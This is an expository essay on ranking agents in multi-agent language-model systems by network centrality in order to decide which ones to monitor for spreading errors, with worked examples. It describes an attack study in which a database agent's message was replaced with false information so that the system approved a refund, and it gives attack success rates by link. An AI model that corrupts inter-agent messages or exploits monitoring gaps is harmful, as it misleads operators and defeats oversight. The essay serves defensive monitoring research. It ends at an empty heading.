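# Network centrality as a guide to which language-model agents to monitor when errors spread

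## Agents, messages and what makes an agent critical

Network centrality measures score the nodes of a network by their position in it. Sociologists, and later physicists and computer scientists, devised them to find the people or web pages that matter most when something spreads. Language models that write to one another also form a network, and errors spread through it. An operator who cannot check everything might use centrality scores to decide which models to watch. Whether those are the right models to watch depends a good deal on what the models do with the messages they receive.

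A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. An agent is such a model together with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a web browser or a database query. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software around the model, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as text. The same software connects agents to each other. An agent's input is one long text that contains its standing instructions, the task, any tool results and whatever other agents have written to it. Agent A sends agent B a message when the software copies A's output into B's input. B then writes its own text, which the software may pass to C.

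Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built a customer-service system of five agents that approves or denies refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. One agent faces the customer, one handles the database, one handles company policy, one handles transactions, and a supervisor oversees them. In one case, the system correctly denied a request. The researchers then ran the task again and changed only the database agent's message, which they intercepted and replaced with relevant-sounding but false information. This time the system approved the request. Each agent sees only the records its own role requires, so the agents further along had little to check the false message against.

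Errors of this kind can occur without an attacker. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run, on models that are now old, in which a phone agent left out the required username format. As a result, the logins failed and so did the task.

### Drawing the system as a graph

The communication graph of such a system is a directed graph with a node for each agent and an arrow from agent j to agent i wherever j's output enters i's input. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, write it as a table of zeros and ones, the adjacency matrix A, with a<sub>ij</sub> = 1 when the output of j goes into the context of i. The same agents can have very different graphs. Five agents have 4 links in a chain, 8 if one is a hub that sends messages to and receives messages from each of the other four, and 20 if everyone writes to everyone else.

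Two agents are linked if one's output enters the other's input, so a shared file counts as well as a message. If one agent saves notes and another later reads them, the two are linked even though neither addressed the other. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines multi-agent systems similarly. It requires two or more participants that can be addressed separately, and some way for one's output to influence another, whether through a message, stored data that both use, a group decision or an action that one hands over to the other. The number of underlying models doesn't matter, so five agents can all run on the same one.

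An operator usually has a version of the graph before anything runs, because the configuration lists who may write to whom. That is the declared graph. It records permissions, and a permitted link may carry nothing in a given run, or carry a message that arrives too late to matter. The activated graph keeps only those links whose messages an agent took in before the system produced its result. Li and colleagues score links on the activated graph for this reason, so that an idle link does not earn a high score from its position alone. (Even here, an agent may take in a message and ignore it. The graph shows the opportunity for influence.)

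Declared and activated graphs can differ substantially. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a sequence of agents in which each one receives the original prompt and the accumulated outputs of those before it. If links follow speaking order, the graph is a chain with n − 1 links for n agents. If links show whose output enters whose input, it has n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 links instead of 4. This difference matters for any ranking by position. The third of five agents looks like a bottleneck in the chain, since removing it cuts the first two off from the last two, but removing it from the fuller graph cuts off no one.

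To draw the activated graph, which shows the links a run used, an operator has to store each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Outputs alone show the order in which the agents acted, but not what information each one had at the time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 failed runs for which an earlier benchmark had stored only the outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably tell which agent and step had caused the failure.

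A graph with one node per agent also loses the order of messages. If a coder sends a program to a reviewer, who sends it back with comments for the coder to try again, the graph has a cycle that doesn't show which message came first. Unrolling the graph in time restores the order by using one node per model call instead of one per agent. The node (i, t) represents agent i acting at step t, and an arrow runs from (j, s) to (i, t) if what j wrote at step s is part of what i read at step t. A call can only read text that already exists, so s is always smaller than t, and the unrolled graph has no cycles even if the declared graph does.

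Researchers who trace failures already work at this level of detail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify a mistake by its agent and time step. Their logs include runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system in which an orchestrator directs a few specialised agents. The longest of these logs has 130 entries, and no run involves more than five agents, so the unrolled graph can be far larger than the declared one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that, in scoring, a diagnosis can name the right agent and still miss the faulty step, because one agent may speak many times.

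The time-unrolled graph exists only after the run, and the next run will have a different one. To guide monitoring in advance, an operator has to combine the scores of each agent's calls into one score. Adding them up favours agents that make many calls, while using only the highest score favours an agent that makes a single call at a bad moment.

### Workflows and populations

The systems described so far are workflows, small systems in which agents with set roles pass work along towards one output. (Reid and colleagues use "workflow" only for pipelines whose steps the designer has fixed beforehand.) A population is a large set of similar agents that interact repeatedly as peers and have no single output, as when many simulated users of a social network read and answer each other's posts. Debate systems fall between the two, because their agents are identical and talk over several rounds,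 but the system ends with one answer.

The distinction matters because harm means something different in each. For a population, the natural measure is how many agents end up holding the error. Xie and colleagues define one that fits. Let s<sub>i</sub>(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a given false claim by round t. The coverage of the error is the average over all n agents,

S(t) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(t),

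and the system has reached a false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

Coverage, the share of agents that adopt a false claim, can be misleading in a workflow. If four of five agents adopt the claim but the fifth, which writes the final answer, rejects it, coverage is 0.8 and the answer is right. If only the fifth agent goes wrong, the answer is wrong even though coverage is just 0.2. An agent that spreads errors widely may not be the one that ruins the result, so applying evidence from populations to workflows requires justification.

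### Why an operator has to choose

A monitor is software, a model or a person that checks the messages of a chosen agent or link. If a language model monitors every agent and link, each message requires an extra model call, which delays the next agent. People are slower still. Zhang and colleagues had three experts look for the responsible agent and step in 184 logs of failed runs. This took about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, even though the experts knew from the start that every run had failed.

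The more messages a monitor checks, the more false alarms it also raises. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, independently. Over a run of 130 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. Over 26 messages, a fifth as many, it is 23%. Each false alarm blocks a harmless message or sends someone to look at it.

Li and colleagues saw this drawback in their customer-service system. With a monitor on every link, they prevented 34.0% of attacks, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was 90.9%. With monitors on only a fifth of the links, chosen by a ranking, they still prevented 32.2% of attacks, and accuracy was higher, at 93.3%.

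Ranking links to decide which to monitor works better than choosing them at random only if some links do more harm than others. This was true of the customer-service system, where the most damaging fifth of the links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks when the researchers corrupted one link at a time.

### What "critical" can mean

The advice that the operator should watch the critical agents combines three questions, which can have different answers in the same system.

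Criticality is how much damage follows if a given agent's output, or a given link's message, is wrong. It does not include how often such errors happen. Li and colleagues measure a link's criticality by corrupting its messages and counting how many task results change from right to wrong.

Another is exposure, or where errors are likely to enter. In the same experiments, attacks on links from internal agents such as the supervisor were often the most damaging, succeeding about 70% of the time when the agents formed a ring. But an attacker has to compromise an internal agent or tamper with messages in transit to corrupt such a link. Links carrying a customer's words, or records that users can edit, are much easier to reach, and attacks through them succeeded 5–18% of the time. If p is the probability that an error enters at a link and c is the harm when it does, the expected harm is roughly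 p × c. Taking the success rates at face value as c, a link with c = 18% deserves more attention than one with c = 70% if errors enter there about four times as often.

For honest mistakes, exposure is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues labelled 220 failed runs from three systems and found that agents that act on outside systems, such as those that browse the web or edit code, were responsible for about half of the failures. Planners and orchestrators accounted for 18–29%. These shares combine how often an agent errs with how much its errors matter, and a high share could come from either. They are not quite error rates because only failed runs are counted, so an agent that erred constantly but always had its errors repaired would hardly appear.

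The remaining question, interception, is where best to catch errors as they pass between agents. The best place may be an agent that neither makes many errors nor does much harm with its own. In a hypothetical run, one agent invents a fact, a verifier two steps later lets it through, and the final answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues would blame the invented fact, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. I see no conflict between the two rules, since the first finds the source agent, where the error entered, and the second finds the point at which an agent should have stopped it.

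Where a monitor sits affects which errors it can intercept, at least in simple cases. In a chain, every error that survives has to cross the last link, so a monitor there can detect errors from all the agents upstream, but only late. Yang and colleagues point out that a check meant to prevent harm has to act before the effect becomes irreversible, and by the last link the refund may already have gone out. The evidence of the error may also be gone. A false statement about a customer's purchase can be checked against the database when the database agent makes it, but the word "approve" at the end of the chain looks like any other decision.

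Early errors are also hard to recognise, which weakens the apparent case for checking early. A bad plan can look reasonable until an agent tries to carry it out. In Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' automated method found the faulty step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it fell in the last third.

### Where the ranking methods come from

Opinion-leader research began with a similar question about people: through whom does influence pass? Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected newspapers and radio to change minds, but voters often credited other people instead. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this idea into the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to the less attentive people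 around them. Katz and Lazarsfeld identified leaders through interviews. Later researchers, who had records of who was connected to whom, ranked people by their position in the network, using measures such as PageRank, betweenness and k-shell decomposition. These measures are appealing for agent systems because agents, like people, pass on claims in words, and because an operator often has the whole declared graph in a configuration file, whereas a sociologist has to piece a network together from surveys. Computing a score from that file requires no test runs or record of past failures. However, a ranking by links alone gives each person a single score for all topics, and influence can differ by topic. In Katz and Lazarsfeld's interviews, a woman whose advice others sought on fashion was not especially likely to be the one they asked about politics.

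## How each centrality measure scores an agent

Centrality measures count different things, and their rankings can disagree completely even in a system small enough to work through by hand.

Take a workflow of six agents that answers medical questions. A planner P splits the question in two and sends one part to each of two researchers, R1 and R2. Both report to a synthesiser S, which writes a draft and sends it to a verifier V and an output writer O. The verifier sends comments on the draft to O, and O writes the answer. The communication graph has seven links:

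P→R1, P→R2, R1→S, R2→S, S→V, S→O, V→O.

No agent writes back to an earlier one, so the graph has no cycles. In its adjacency matrix, a<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if agent i reads agent j, so row i shows which agents agent i reads and column j shows which agents read agent j.

### Degree

The degree of a node is its number of links. In a directed graph it splits into out-degree, the number of agents that read a given agent's output, and in-degree, the number of agents whose output it reads:

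out(j) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> and in(i) = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>.

The synthesiser reads from two agents and writes to two, so it has four links, while every other agent has two. In his review *Centrality in Social Networks*, Freeman (1978) divides this count by n − 1, the number of other nodes, so that networks of different sizes can be compared. This gives the synthesiser a score of 0.8 and every other agent 0.4.

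Freeman took a high degree as a sign of potential activity in communication. For an operator, a high degree can be bad, because an agent with many readers passes its errors to all of them, or good, because an agent that reads many others can compare what they tell it. When Li and colleagues ranked the links of their customer-service system, they gave a link a lower risk score if its sender had many outgoing links or its receiver had many incoming ones, because they reasoned that well-connected agents have more chances to check information against other sources. Someone worried about hubs would give these links a higher risk score instead.

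Degree also counts only direct links. The planner and the output writer tie at two links each, although everything else in the system depends on the planner's output and no agent reads the output writer's. Scoring out-degree and in-degree separately breaks this tie, but out-degree still gives the planner the same score as the synthesiser, whose output reaches only V and O.

### Betweenness

Betweenness centrality scores an agent by how often it lies on the shortest routes between other agents. Freeman traces the measure to Anthonisse in 1971 and, independently, to his own work in 1977. To compute it for agent i, take each pair of other agents s and t such that a message could travel from s to t. Count the shortest routes from s to t, σ<sub>st</sub>, and how many of them pass through i, σ<sub>st</sub>(i). Then add up the fractions:

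C<sub>B</sub>(i) = Σ<sub>s≠i≠t</sub> σ<sub>st</sub>(i) / σ<sub>st</sub>.

If two shortest routes tie, each counts for half.

Freeman assumed that every link works both ways, so he counted each pair once. *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) extends the measure to one-way links, where a route from s to t does not guarantee a route back, so the sum runs over ordered pairs. Some versions halve the result to keep it comparable with Freeman's, so two programs can report scores that differ by a factor of two for the same graph. The scores below are not halved.

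In the example, any message from P, R1 or R2 to V or O has to pass through S, so S scores 6, one point for each ordered pair. The two researchers, R1 and R2, share the shortest routes from P to S, V and O, so each gets half a point per route, or 1.5 in total. P, V and O score 0. P receives no messages and O sends none, so neither can lie between two other agents. V lies on a route from S to O, but the direct link S→O is shorter.

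White and Borgatti judge how high a score is by dividing it by the highest score any node could have in a graph with the same numbers of senders and receivers. If n<sub>I</sub> nodes have incoming links, n<sub>O</sub> have outgoing links and n<sub>S</sub> have both, that maximum is (n<sub>I</sub> − 1)(n<sub>O</sub> − 1) − (n<sub>S</sub> − 1). Here it is 4 × 4 − 3 = 13, so the synthesiser's score of 6 is 46% of the maximum.

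A high betweenness score means that others depend on the agent to relay their messages. Freeman describes the idea, which goes back to earlier work on small groups, as influence "by withholding or distorting information in transmission". White and Borgatti likewise write that a go-between can "distort or falsify" what passes through. This resembles what an operator fears from a faulty agent, which is probably why betweenness is a popular choice for agent systems. But it covers only the damage an agent can do to other agents' messages, not the errors it produces itself. In any one-way workflow, the first and last agents score 0, even if a bad plan or a wrong final answer would be disastrous. In a chain of five agents, the scores are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

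The verifier's betweenness is 0 for a different reason, because the synthesiser also sends its draft directly to O and the shortest paths from other agents to O therefore bypass V. If the synthesiser sent its draft only to the verifier, which passed it on with comments, every path to O would run through V and the verifier's betweenness would rise from 0 to 4. In the original graph, V's score would be 0 even if O ignored the draft and copied whatever V wrote.

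Betweenness can also be calculated for links, by counting the share of shortest routes that cross each one. Li and colleagues include this measure among the features of their ranking. In the example, the links R1→S and R2→S score highest, at 4.5 each. S→V and S→O score 4 each, the links from P score 2.5 each, and V→O scores 1. An operator who can check only one message would therefore check a researcher's report, although the researchers themselves score far below the synthesiser. A link's score includes routes that start or end at either of its two agents, whereas an agent's score excludes routes that start or end at that agent.

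### Katz and eigenvector centrality

Researchers usually measured a person's status in a group by counting how often other members named that person in answer to a question. The index in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* (Katz, 1953) also takes into account who did the naming, who named those people, and so on back along chains of any length. Longer chains count for less because Katz treats the weight α as the chance that a single link is effective, so a chain of k links has weight α<sup>k</sup>.

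His example is a made-up group of six people. F is named four times, D three times and A only twice, but A's two mentions come from F and D. With α = 0.5, A rises to first place, just ahead of F. B and C, who are named only by each other, fall to the bottom.

Katz added up the chains that end at a person. To see how far an agent's output can travel, one adds up the chains that start at it instead. The resulting score, outgoing Katz, satisfies

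k<sub>j</sub> = α Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> (1 + k<sub>i</sub>).

Each reader of agent j contributes one plus its own score, and agent j's score is the total multiplied by α. In the example, with α = 0.5, the scores can be worked out backwards from the output writer, which has no readers and so scores 0. The verifier's only reader is the output writer, so it scores 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 0.5. The synthesiser's readers are the verifier, which contributes 1.5, and the output writer, which contributes 1, so it scores 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Each researcher is read only by the synthesiser and scores 0.5 × (1 + 1.25) = 1.125. The planner is read by both researchers and scores 0.5 × (2.125 + 2.125) = 2.125.

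Unlike betweenness, this measure scores the planner (P) well above the other agents. P has two chains of one link, two of two links, four of three links and two of four links. Chains that end at the same agent, such as the two from P to S, count separately, so the score is not the number of agents that an error from P would reach.

The choice of α can change the ranking. The synthesiser scores 2α + α² and each researcher scores α + 2α² + α³, so the synthesiser ranks higher when α is below about 0.62 and the researchers rank higher when it is above. The order changes because the synthesiser has more direct readers, but a researcher's message can travel further. To tell which ranking applies, an operator would need to know roughly how much of an error survives each link.

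In graphs with cycles, α also has an upper limit, because chains can loop forever. Their sum is finite only if α is smaller than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, roughly the factor by which the number of chains grows with each added link. Five agents that all write to each other have λ = 4, so α has to stay below 0.25. In large networks, α may have to be tiny. *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks* (Ghorbani, Jiao and Zhou, 2026) uses 0.005 for ten online networks, the largest with 1.1 million users. The six-agent example has no cycles, so its chains end after at most four links and any α works.

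Eigenvector centrality, which Phillip Bonacich proposed in 1972, keeps the idea that a node's importance comes from its neighbours but drops the fixed contribution of one. A node's score is then simply proportional to the sum of the scores of the nodes that link to it:

λx<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>.

Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if it reads other high-scoring agents, so some agent must have a nonzero score to begin with. *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations* (Bonacich and Lloyd, 2001) describes the problem this causes in one-way networks much like the example. The planner reads no one, so its score is 0. The researchers read only the planner, so they also score 0, as does every later agent up to and including the output writer. Scoring agents by who reads them instead doesn't help, because no one reads the output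 writer, and the zeros then spread from there back to the planner.

A single feedback link can raise some scores above zero. If the verifier also sends its comments back to the synthesiser for another draft, S and V get equal scores and O gets twice as much. The planner and the researchers, which come before the loop, still score 0. Bonacich and Lloyd fix this by giving every node a base score of one, regardless of its links, and they show that the result equals Katz's measure plus a constant.

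Some operators might prefer to treat all links as two-way, which always gives usable scores in a connected graph. In the example, the synthesiser then scores 1.00, the verifier and output writer 0.67, the researchers 0.59 and the planner 0.47. It is odd for the planner to rank last, since every agent's work depends on it. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) compares eigenvector centrality with its own method on 30 agent workflows, ten of which are chains. The directed version gives every agent in a one-way chain a score of 0, so ranking them requires a further choice about how to treat the links.

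### PageRank

PageRank comes from Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which presents the prototype of Google. They imagine a surfer who starts on a random page and keeps clicking on random links, but now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. With n nodes, it satisfies

x<sub>i</sub> = (1 − d)/n + d Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub> / c<sub>j</sub>,

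where c<sub>j</sub> is the out-degree of node j and d, the damping factor, is the probability of following a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set d to 0.85. (They print the first term as 1 − d, without dividing by n. The scores then add up to n and not, as they state, to one. The order is the same.)

A page scores highly if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. This resembles Katz's measure, except that dividing by c<sub>j</sub> makes a node share its score among all the nodes it links to. A link from a page that links to two others is therefore worth more than one from an equally important page that links to two hundred.

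The output writer has no outgoing links, so the surfer would get stuck there. The usual solution is to let the surfer jump from such a node to any node with equal probability. *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) points out that this choice doesn't affect the ranking. It multiplies all scores by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

Every agent in the example therefore gets the same basic amount b from random jumps. An agent with outgoing links splits 0.85 of its score equally among them. The planner has no incoming links, so it scores b. Each researcher receives half of what the planner passes on and scores b + 0.85 × b/2 = 1.425b. The synthesiser receives from both researchers and scores about 3.42b. Half of what it passes on goes to the verifier, which scores about 2.45b. The output writer receives the other half and everything the verifier passes on, so it scores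 about 4.54b. The six scores add up to one, so b is about 0.07. The output writer scores highest, at 0.32, and the planner lowest, at 0.07.

In a graph with cycles, the agents can't be scored one after another, because some of their scores depend on each other. Instead, a computer starts every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) shows that there is exactly one solution and that after k rounds the scores fall short of it by d<sup>k</sup> in total. With d = 0.85, the shortfall is less than 1% after 29 rounds, which takes negligible computation for a system of agents.

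### Which way the links point

On a communication graph, PageRank gives the highest scores to the agents that receive the most text. A link on the web points towards a source that people found useful, and in Katz's groups an arrow points from the person who names someone to the person named. A message arrow points the other way, from the agent that has influence to the agent it influences. An operator might therefore compute PageRank correctly and still wrongly conclude that the planner is the least important agent.

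PageRank computed with all seven links reversed, sometimes called reverse PageRank or CheiRank, ranks agents as senders. The surfer now starts at a random agent and moves backwards along the messages, from reader to sender. In the example, the planner scores highest at 0.33, followed by the synthesiser at 0.19, the researchers at 0.15 each, the verifier at 0.10 and the output writer at 0.07.

The reversal also changes what the division by c<sub>j</sub> means. In message direction, the synthesiser's score splits between its two readers, as if V and O each got half of the draft, though both receive all of it. With the links reversed, the output writer's score splits between the two agents it reads. This is easier to defend, because an agent that reads several messages can let each of them determine only part of what it writes. (Equal shares are still a guess.)

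Published graphs differ in whether their arrows run with or against the flow of information. Ghorbani and colleagues draw an arrow from u to v if u can receive information from v, so the arrows run against the flow and ordinary PageRank ranks senders. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studies Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, and draws an arrow from each commenter to the post's author, which again runs from reader to writer. Only about 1% of these links were matched by one in the other direction, so reversing the arrows would change nearly the whole graph.

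The same mistake is possible with Katz's measure, but harder to notice. Katz sums the columns of a matrix whose rows represent the people who name others, which gives incoming chains. The adjacency matrix used here has the receiving agents as its rows, so the same column sums give outgoing chains. Katz's formula can therefore produce one ranking or its near opposite, depending on how the matrix was stored. A quick check is to look up the score of an agent that only sends, such as the planner, which will come last if the program is ranking receivers.

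This mistake does not affect betweenness. Reversing every link also reverses every shortest route, but each route still passes through the same agents, so the synthesiser still scores 6 and the researchers 1.5. Ignoring direction altogether does change the scores. The planner then gets 0.5 for a route from R1 to R2 through P, which no message can take.

Which direction of PageRank to use depends on the purpose. The senders' ranking is relevant to errors that start at a given agent. The receivers' ranking comes closer to showing where errors from many agents would pass, and so where a monitor might intercept them, but it favours agents at the end of the workflow, where it may be too late to act.

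A further variant focuses on the final answer, because harm in a workflow usually means that this answer is wrong. Brin and Page mention that the surfer's random jumps can all lead to a single chosen page. If the links are reversed and every jump leads to the output writer, the surfer repeatedly traces the final answer back to its sources. O then has 0.29, S 0.23, P 0.16, V 0.12 and each researcher 0.10. Among the agents upstream of O, the synthesiser now ranks above the planner, so an operator has to choose where the surfer starts as well as the direction of the links.

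### k-shell decomposition

The measures so far give each node a score of its own. k-shell decomposition instead sorts nodes into layers, from the edge of the network to its core. The procedure is older, but Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, made the case for using it to find the people from whom something spreads furthest. It treats links as two-way and works by pruning:

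1. Remove every node with at most one link. This may leave other nodes with at most one link, so remove those too, and continue until none remain. All the removed nodes form shell 1.
2. Do the same with nodes that have at most two remaining links. They form shell 2.
3. Raise the limit by one each time until the network is empty.

A high shell number means that a node belongs to a group whose members all have many links to one another. Someone with a hundred contacts who know nobody else is only in shell 1, because the method removes the contacts first and this leaves the person at the centre with no links, whereas someone with ten links inside a tightly connected group may be in shell 10. Kitsak and colleagues applied the method to networks such as the friendships among 3.4 million members of LiveJournal, where many hubs lie in the outer shells.

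In the six-agent example, every agent has at least two links, so the first step removes no agents. The second step removes P, R1, R2, V and O, which leaves the synthesiser with no links, so it is removed too. All six agents are in shell 2, so the measure doesn't help an operator choose between them.

K-shell decomposition gives every agent the same score in the most common designs for small agent systems. In a chain, all agents are in shell 1. The same is true when a central orchestrator exchanges messages with four separate agents, so the method fails to single out the orchestrator even though every message passes through it. In a ring, all agents are in shell 2, and if five agents all write to each other, all are in shell 4.

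Irregular graphs can produce more than one shell, but the result may depend on a single link. If the synthesiser no longer writes directly to the output writer, the output writer has one link and drops out in the first step. That leaves the verifier with one link, so it drops out too, while the other four agents form a ring and stay in shell 2. The same change that raised the verifier's betweenness from 0 to 4 moves it to the outermost shell.

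### How far the rankings disagree

The scores for the original graph, with two researchers who tie on every measure, are as follows.

| Agent | Links in / out | Betweenness | Outgoing Katz, α = 0.5 | PageRank, message direction | PageRank, links reversed | k-shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner P | 0 / 2 | 0 | 2.125 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Researchers R1, R2 (each) | 1 / 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 |
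| Synthesiser S | 2 / 2 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Verifier V | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Output writer O | 2 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 2 |

The synthesiser ranks highest by total degree and betweenness, the planner by outgoing Katz and reversed PageRank, and the output writer by PageRank in message direction. For an operator with only one monitor, the synthesiser is a reasonable compromise because it ranks first or second on all of these measures. But the measures are all calculated from the same seven links, so their agreement is weak evidence that errors at the synthesiser do the most harm.

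The measures also disagree in larger systems. Price and colleagues also linked Moltbook agents that had posted in the same forum section, and ranked them by degree and by betweenness. Only four agents appeared in both top tens, and the agent with the highest betweenness was not among the ten with the most links. Degree hardly separated its top ten, whose scores were all within 2% of the maximum, whereas the third-highest betweenness score was less than a fifth of the highest. Posting in the same section is a looser tie than reading another agent's message, so these rankings are better evidence of how the measures differ than of who influences whom on Moltbook.

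The verifier scores poorly on almost every measure in the table, even though it is the one agent whose job is to stop errors. None of the formulas takes that job into account. Giloni and colleagues criticize centrality measures in general for capturing the structure of a workflow but not what its agents do and write. In this workflow, swapping the two researcher agents, R1 and R2, leaves the graph unchanged, so any measure that uses only the graph must give them the same score, even if R1 looks up the maximum safe dose of a drug and R2 looks up the year it came on the market.

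## The spreading process each measure assumes

A centrality score predicts how far an error spreads only if errors travel the way its formula assumes. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, made this argument for social networks. He classified flows by their route and by what happens at each step. The route may be a shortest path, a path that never visits a node twice, a trail that never uses a link twice, or a walk, which may repeat nodes and links. At each step, the holder may give the item away, as with a parcel, or keep it and pass a copy to one neighbour at a time, as with gossip, or to all neighbours at once, as with a broadcast.

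Betweenness suits flows that move like parcels, taking the shortest route to a known destination. In Borgatti's simulations, standard centrality formulas gave wrong results for flows that did not match their assumptions, and he concluded that the most common measures do not fit most of the flows that interest researchers.

Messages between agents behave like broadcasts, in that every reader gets a copy and the sender keeps its own. In a graph with cycles, a claim can come back to the agent that first wrote it. In the medical workflow of the last section, an error in the synthesiser's draft reaches the output writer both directly and through the verifier, regardless of which route is shorter. For copying along unrestricted walks, Borgatti recommends degree, eigenvector centrality and closeness (which scores a node by its distance from the others), but not betweenness.

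PageRank allows detours, but its random surfer is in only one place at a time. The same is true of the version of betweenness that Mark Newman proposed in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, in which a message moves at random until it reaches its target.

A centrality ranking can stay mostly the same even when the measure assumes the wrong kind of flow. *Analysis of network flows in complex networks*, a thesis that builds on Borgatti's work, compares the usual closeness and betweenness scores with versions based on recorded journeys by passengers and by players of navigation games. The rankings were surprisingly stable overall, but some nodes, including some near the top, changed rank a lot. An operator who can monitor only the top two or three agents could therefore choose the wrong ones. The passengers and players also moved through the network as parcels do, without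 being copied, so the comparison doesn't show how much copying changes a ranking.

### Averaging

Eigenvector scores also arise from a model of opinion that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate of a safe dose, and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers it reads, usually including its own:

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(t), where agent i's weights add up to one.

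If every agent can reach every other and gives some weight to its own number, they all converge on the same value, Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(0). The share π<sub>j</sub> is agent j's influence on the consensus. It satisfies π<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>, so an agent has influence if influential agents give it weight. This is eigenvector centrality computed on weights instead of links. If agents weight everything they read equally, it is also reversed PageRank without the random jumps. With equal weights, in a star where a hub exchanges messages with four workers, the hub's first estimate makes up 38% of the consensus and each worker's 15%.

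Averaging dilutes an error, since the consensus always lies between the lowest and highest starting values. That may be reasonable for estimates, but a claim such as "the customer has a receipt" has no halfway point. The averaging model also fits one-way workflows poorly. In the medical example, the planner keeps its number because it reads no other agent's output. The other agents repeatedly average what comes from upstream until they all hold the planner's number, so the planner gets all the influence and an error that starts at the synthesiser disappears. In a real run, the synthesiser may write only once, and its error may go straight into the answer.

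### Infection

For claims that an agent either adopts or does not, Xie and colleagues use a model of infection. As before, s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent i holds a false claim in round t. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ per round. The transmission rate β is the chance that one upstream agent with the claim passes it on in one round. If these chances are independent,

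s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) [1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − β a<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>(t))].

The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that do not yet hold it and successfully receive it from at least one sender.

While the claim is still rare, 1 − s<sub>i</sub> is close to one and products of two small probabilities are negligible. The square bracket then reduces to β Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>(t), and the equations for all agents become

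s(t+1) ≈ M s(t), with M = (1 − δ)I + βA,

where I is the identity matrix. After t rounds, s(t) ≈ M<sup>t</sup> s(0).

Now suppose that every agent can reach every other. The adjacency matrix A then has a largest eigenvalue ρ(A), called its spectral radius, and two eigenvectors that belong to it and have only positive entries. The right eigenvector u satisfies Au = ρ(A)u, and the left eigenvector v satisfies v<sup>T</sup>A = ρ(A)v<sup>T</sup>. Both are also eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalue

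g = 1 − δ + βρ(A).

Each multiplication by M stretches the part of s that lies along u by the factor g. As long as δ is below one, all other parts grow more slowly or shrink faster, so after enough rounds

s(t) ≈ g<sup>t</sup> · (v<sup>T</sup>s(0) / v<sup>T</sup>u) · u.

If the error starts at agent j alone, s(0) is zero everywhere except at j, and v<sup>T</sup>s(0) is proportional to v<sub>j</sub>. Nothing else in the formula depends on the source. The long-run effect of a source agent is therefore proportional to its entry in the left leading eigenvector. Written out, ρ(A)v<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>i</sub>, so an agent scores highly if its readers do. The right eigenvector u shows where the error accumulates, so it ranks receivers. (Xie and colleagues mention only a "principal eigenvector". In their star, all links run both ways, so the two are the same.)

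The same formula gives the growth test. A rare error spreads if g is above one, which means

βρ(A) > δ.

Five agents in a star have ρ(A) = 2, and five that all write to each other have ρ(A) = 4. With β = 0.1, an error grows in the star if each agent's chance of dropping it is below 20% per round, and in the fully connected group if that chance is below 40%. The rates β and δ affect whether an error grows but not the ranking of sources, because the model uses the same rates everywhere.

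### Workflows without cycles

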